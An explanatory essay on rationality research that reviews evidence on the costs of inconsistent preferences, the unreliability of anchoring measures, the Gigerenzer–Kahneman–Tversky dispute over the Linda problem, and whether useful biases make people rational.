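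Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether people lost anything by them. In all four, people reversed their preferences less often or lost less once someone exploited the reversals. In the experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), the reversal rate fell from 33% to half that after three rounds and to below 5% after nine. Arkes and colleagues found no measured losses in 200 publications on another consistency rule, that adding an option should not change which of the existing ones a person prefers. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look.

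They acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Hardly any of the articles looked for costs, and the four that did found losses large enough for people to learn from. The people in those four studies also got unusually clear feedback, because someone took their money immediately and repeatedly. A family that holds inconsistent views about insurance and savings might never notice what the inconsistency costs. The experiments therefore show that people can correct an inconsistency when feedback is quick and clear, but not that inconsistency is harmless.

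More direct evidence comes from Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about screening for prostate cancer with the PSA blood test. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another under Bayes' rule and how close they were to the scientific evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. With 125 people, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.18. The men's beliefs did not explain whether they had taken the test, so the survey provides little evidence on whether consistency leads to better decisions.

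In another experiment (Berg, Eckel and Johnson, 2011), more than 800 people worked through 72 problems about money. Those who broke the rules of consistency over time and of expected utility earned more on average. But a person who always chooses a smaller payment now over a larger one later is consistent and earns less, so average earnings are a good measure of success only for people who want to maximise them.

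Consistency does have a mathematical connection with accuracy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that Linda, the outspoken philosophy graduate, is a bank teller, and a 20% chance that she is both a bank teller and a feminist. A common measure of error is the squared gap between each probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The table compares these estimates with a consistent pair, 12.5% for each statement.

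| The truth about Linda | Total error of 5% and 20% | Total error of 12.5% and 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Not a bank teller | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | 0.943 | 0.781 |
| A feminist bank teller | 1.543 | 1.531 |

The consistent pair has a smaller error whatever Linda turns out to be. Any inconsistent set of probabilities has a consistent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case. But the person cannot tell from the inconsistency alone which estimate to change. Raising the 5% to 20% would also remove the inconsistency, and would nearly double the error if Linda is not a bank teller, which is by far the most likely case.

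People with consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong. Arkes and colleagues give the example of being 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does, which is perfectly consistent. A similar belief within the South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

### Comparing people by how strongly they anchor

None of this evidence concerns anchoring. To find out whether easily anchored people fare worse, researchers would first have to identify them. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, found that researchers can seldom do this with current tests. They gathered data from 41 studies with 9,825 people who each answered at least two anchoring questions. If some people are generally prone to anchoring, those who stay close to the anchor on one question should do so on others, but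 the average correlation between questions was only 0.126.

Adding questions helps, because chance differences between them partly cancel out. The reliability of a test with *k* questions that correlate at *r* is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The studies typically used six questions, which gives a reliability of 0.46, where 1 is perfect. Unreliable scores make real relationships harder to detect. If the true correlation between proneness to anchoring and debt were 0.3, researchers who measured debt perfectly would expect to see a correlation of only about 0.2. A study of 151 people, the median size, would miss a correlation that small about three times in ten.

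By the same formula, 17 questions should bring reliability to about 0.7, a common minimum for this kind of test, but Weber and Röseler's 17 questions did not produce reliable scores. In the few studies that did get reliable scores, the scores mostly reflected whether a person tended to give large numbers. If every anchor is too high, a person who guesses high about everything will look easily anchored.

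Claims that intelligent, narcissistic or open-minded people anchor more or less than others are therefore doubtful, and so is any finding that anchoring is unrelated to success in life. Röseler and colleagues also consider that anchoring may affect everyone about equally. If so, comparing people will never show whether anchoring is useful, and only experiments that change the anchor will help.

### The Linda problem and the dispute of 1996

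The comparisons so far rest on the assumption that the textbook answer is right, or at least a reasonable starting point. Gerd Gigerenzer had attacked this assumption for years before Kahneman and Tversky answered him in *Psychological Review* in 1996, and he replied in the same issue. Much of the argument was about Linda, a fictional woman whom most people think more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

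Gigerenzer thought that many of these people were sensibly answering a different question. As Boudry and colleagues explain, "probable" can also mean plausible or well supported. Linda's student politics are irrelevant to a question about mathematical probability, so readers who expect the description to matter may look for a meaning that makes it relevant. They may also take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist, because it is printed beside the longer statement.

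He also made a more radical argument based on the frequentist view that a probability is a relative frequency, such as the share of fifty-year-old pub owners in Bavaria who die in a given year. Linda is a single person, so a strict frequentist would say that she has no probability of being a bank teller and that no answer can break the rules of probability. He supported this with evidence that people do much better when they reason about frequencies, for example when asked about 200 women like Linda.

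Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had already reported in 1983 that stating problems as frequencies helps, but that judgments of frequency also contain systematic errors. They thought Gigerenzer's view of probability "far too restrictive", because many important decisions concern events that happen only once. Gigerenzer objected that heuristics such as representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it seems) were too vague to explain anything. They answered that researchers could test for these heuristics without a formal model.

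Another problem shows how much frequencies can help. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues told staff and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, then asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease. Out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so the answer is about 2%. Only 18% of those asked came close, and 45% said 95%. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby stated the problem in frequencies, 76% of people were right. Success rates are usually lower. A meta-analysis of similar experiments found that, in the simplest designs, 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with frequencies.

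The conversational explanation of Linda is plausible but incomplete. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people broke the rule when they bet real money. If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 3% chance that she is both a bank teller and a feminist, a bet that pays $10 is worth 50 cents in the first case and 30 cents in the second. Someone choosing a bet doesn't have to interpret "probable", though they could still misread "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". In later experiments that Kahneman ran with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, the error sometimes persisted even when the question was put in terms of frequencies.

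### How much the two camps disagree

Samuels, Stich and Bishop argue in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that the two camps mostly agree, apart from their rhetoric. Kahneman and Tversky's camp holds that many judgments about probability break the rules because people rely on heuristics. Gigerenzer and the evolutionary psychologists hold that many other judgments follow the rules because people have abilities suited to the information their ancestors had, such as counts of events. Both claims can be true, and careful members of either camp don't say that people always reason badly or always reason well.

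They also object to Gigerenzer's frequentist defence. If questions about Linda's probability are meaningless, people should be puzzled by them, and anyone who gives a number has still made a mistake. Gigerenzer has also taught doctors to convert probabilities into frequencies so that they make better diagnoses, which implies that something was wrong with their original answers. These objections are convincing, but they don't affect his conversational argument.

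The agreement that Samuels and colleagues describe is real but limited, since accepting that many judgments are wrong and many are right leaves open how often people go wrong in everyday life. They also compare the camps separately under each standard, such as consistency or accuracy, without asking which standard should count for most. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) discusses Kenneth Hammond's claim that conclusions about people's competence depend on whether researchers look for consistency or for agreement with the facts. Arkes and colleagues clearly disagree with most of the field about which standard should count, because they deny that consistency is a universal test of rationality.

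One of their examples is a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when a single apple remains in the basket, but would take an apple if there were two. Under the consistency rules, he seems to have reversed his preference merely because the host added an apple. A defender of the rules can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different acts, so he has not been inconsistent. This reply works, but only because it takes his manners into account. The example shows that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person cares about.

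### Who deserves the credit

Boudry and colleagues argue that even a beneficial bias does not make the person who has it rational. Some cicadas emerge every 17 years, and because 17 is a prime number, predators with shorter cycles find it harder to keep pace with them. Selection produced this timing, not any reasoning by the cicadas. Similarly, if selection made people superstitious because missing a real cause was worse than imagining a false one, that would explain why they are superstitious, but someone who thinks black cats bring bad luck is still mistaken.

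Boudry and colleagues call the error of moving from one to the other a "locus shift", because it transfers credit from natural selection to the individual. They apply the argument to the gambler's fallacy. Steven Pinker has suggested that expecting a run to end is sensible in nature, where, for example, five days of rain may mean that sunshine is coming. Boudry and colleagues reply that this is still a fallacy in a world with casinos. It may be reasonable for someone who has never seen a roulette wheel to expect it to behave like the weather, but not for a regular player who understands how the wheel works to think red is due.

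A useful bias may benefit an individual's genes rather than the individual. A bee that stings an intruder dies, but the relatives it protects pass on many of the same genes.

The argument does not count against every defence of human reasoning. People who read "probable" as "plausible" in the Linda problem have a reason of their own for their answer. So do doctors who give little weight to how rare a disease is in the whole population, because their patients usually have symptoms and so are not a random sample. These defences rest on what people know, not on evolution.

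Defenders of ecological rationality also have a good reply that does not depend on evolution. They care whether a rule works where a person now uses it, and researchers can measure that. Take-the-best, for instance, can predict new cases as well as a full calculation, so someone who uses it in the right setting does well at finding the truth. That person does not need to understand the statistics. A fielder can run to a ball by keeping it at a constant angle in view without being able to describe the method, and it would be odd to call that fielder unreasonable. Boudry and colleagues accept that some people can explain why recognising a name is a useful clue and stop relying on it when they know better. They think such people deserve credit, but that the words "rational" and "irrational" do not apply to the fielder.

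The reply is even stronger when no one knows the probabilities. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) criticises bias researchers for treating logical consistency and Bayesian updating as universal norms for individuals. Nobody can be fully consistent either, because testing whether a set of beliefs about 150 yes-or-no facts could all be true may require going through up to 2<sup>150</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>45</sup>. Gigerenzer (2021) concludes that psychologists, who study what minds can do and in which environments, can help determine what is rational.

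This excuses people from checking everything, but not from checking the two statements about Linda, which takes a moment. It also doesn't justify the roulette player's rule, which fails where he uses it. And if success is the standard, people are rational only when they succeed. Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, agrees with Gigerenzer's camp that researchers should judge people by their own goals, but finds much evidence that people often miss those goals, whether practical benefits or true beliefs.

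### Useful and well supported

In this dispute, a belief can be judged by whether it is useful to the person who holds it or by whether that person's evidence supports it. Hypothetical cases suggest that accepting the verdict on one standard does not require rejecting the verdict on the other.

| Case | Useful? | Supported by the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller guesses that the city she has heard of is the larger one, because large cities are in the news more | Yes | Yes |
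| A walker is certain that every wild mushroom is deadly | Yes | No |
| A commuter works out exactly when the bus leaves, and misses it while doing so | No | Yes |
| A gambler is certain that red is due, and doubles his stake | No | No |

The walker's belief can keep her safe and still be false. Whether it is useful depends on what happens to her because she holds it, while whether it is supported depends on her reasons for holding it. Showing that the belief is useful therefore doesn't answer the objection that it is unfounded, or vice versa.

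The two questions can still have different answers in practice, for example when a teacher decides what to tell beginners about mushrooms. "Never eat one" may be better advice than an accurate lecture that half the class will forget. But to know that, the teacher needs well-founded beliefs about how many mushrooms are poisonous and how much beginners remember. Any claim that a bias is useful likewise needs evidence.

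McKay and Efferson's argument about cautious policies implies that the walker could be just as safe without the error. If she believed that a few kinds are deadly and that she can't tell which, she would leave all of them alone.
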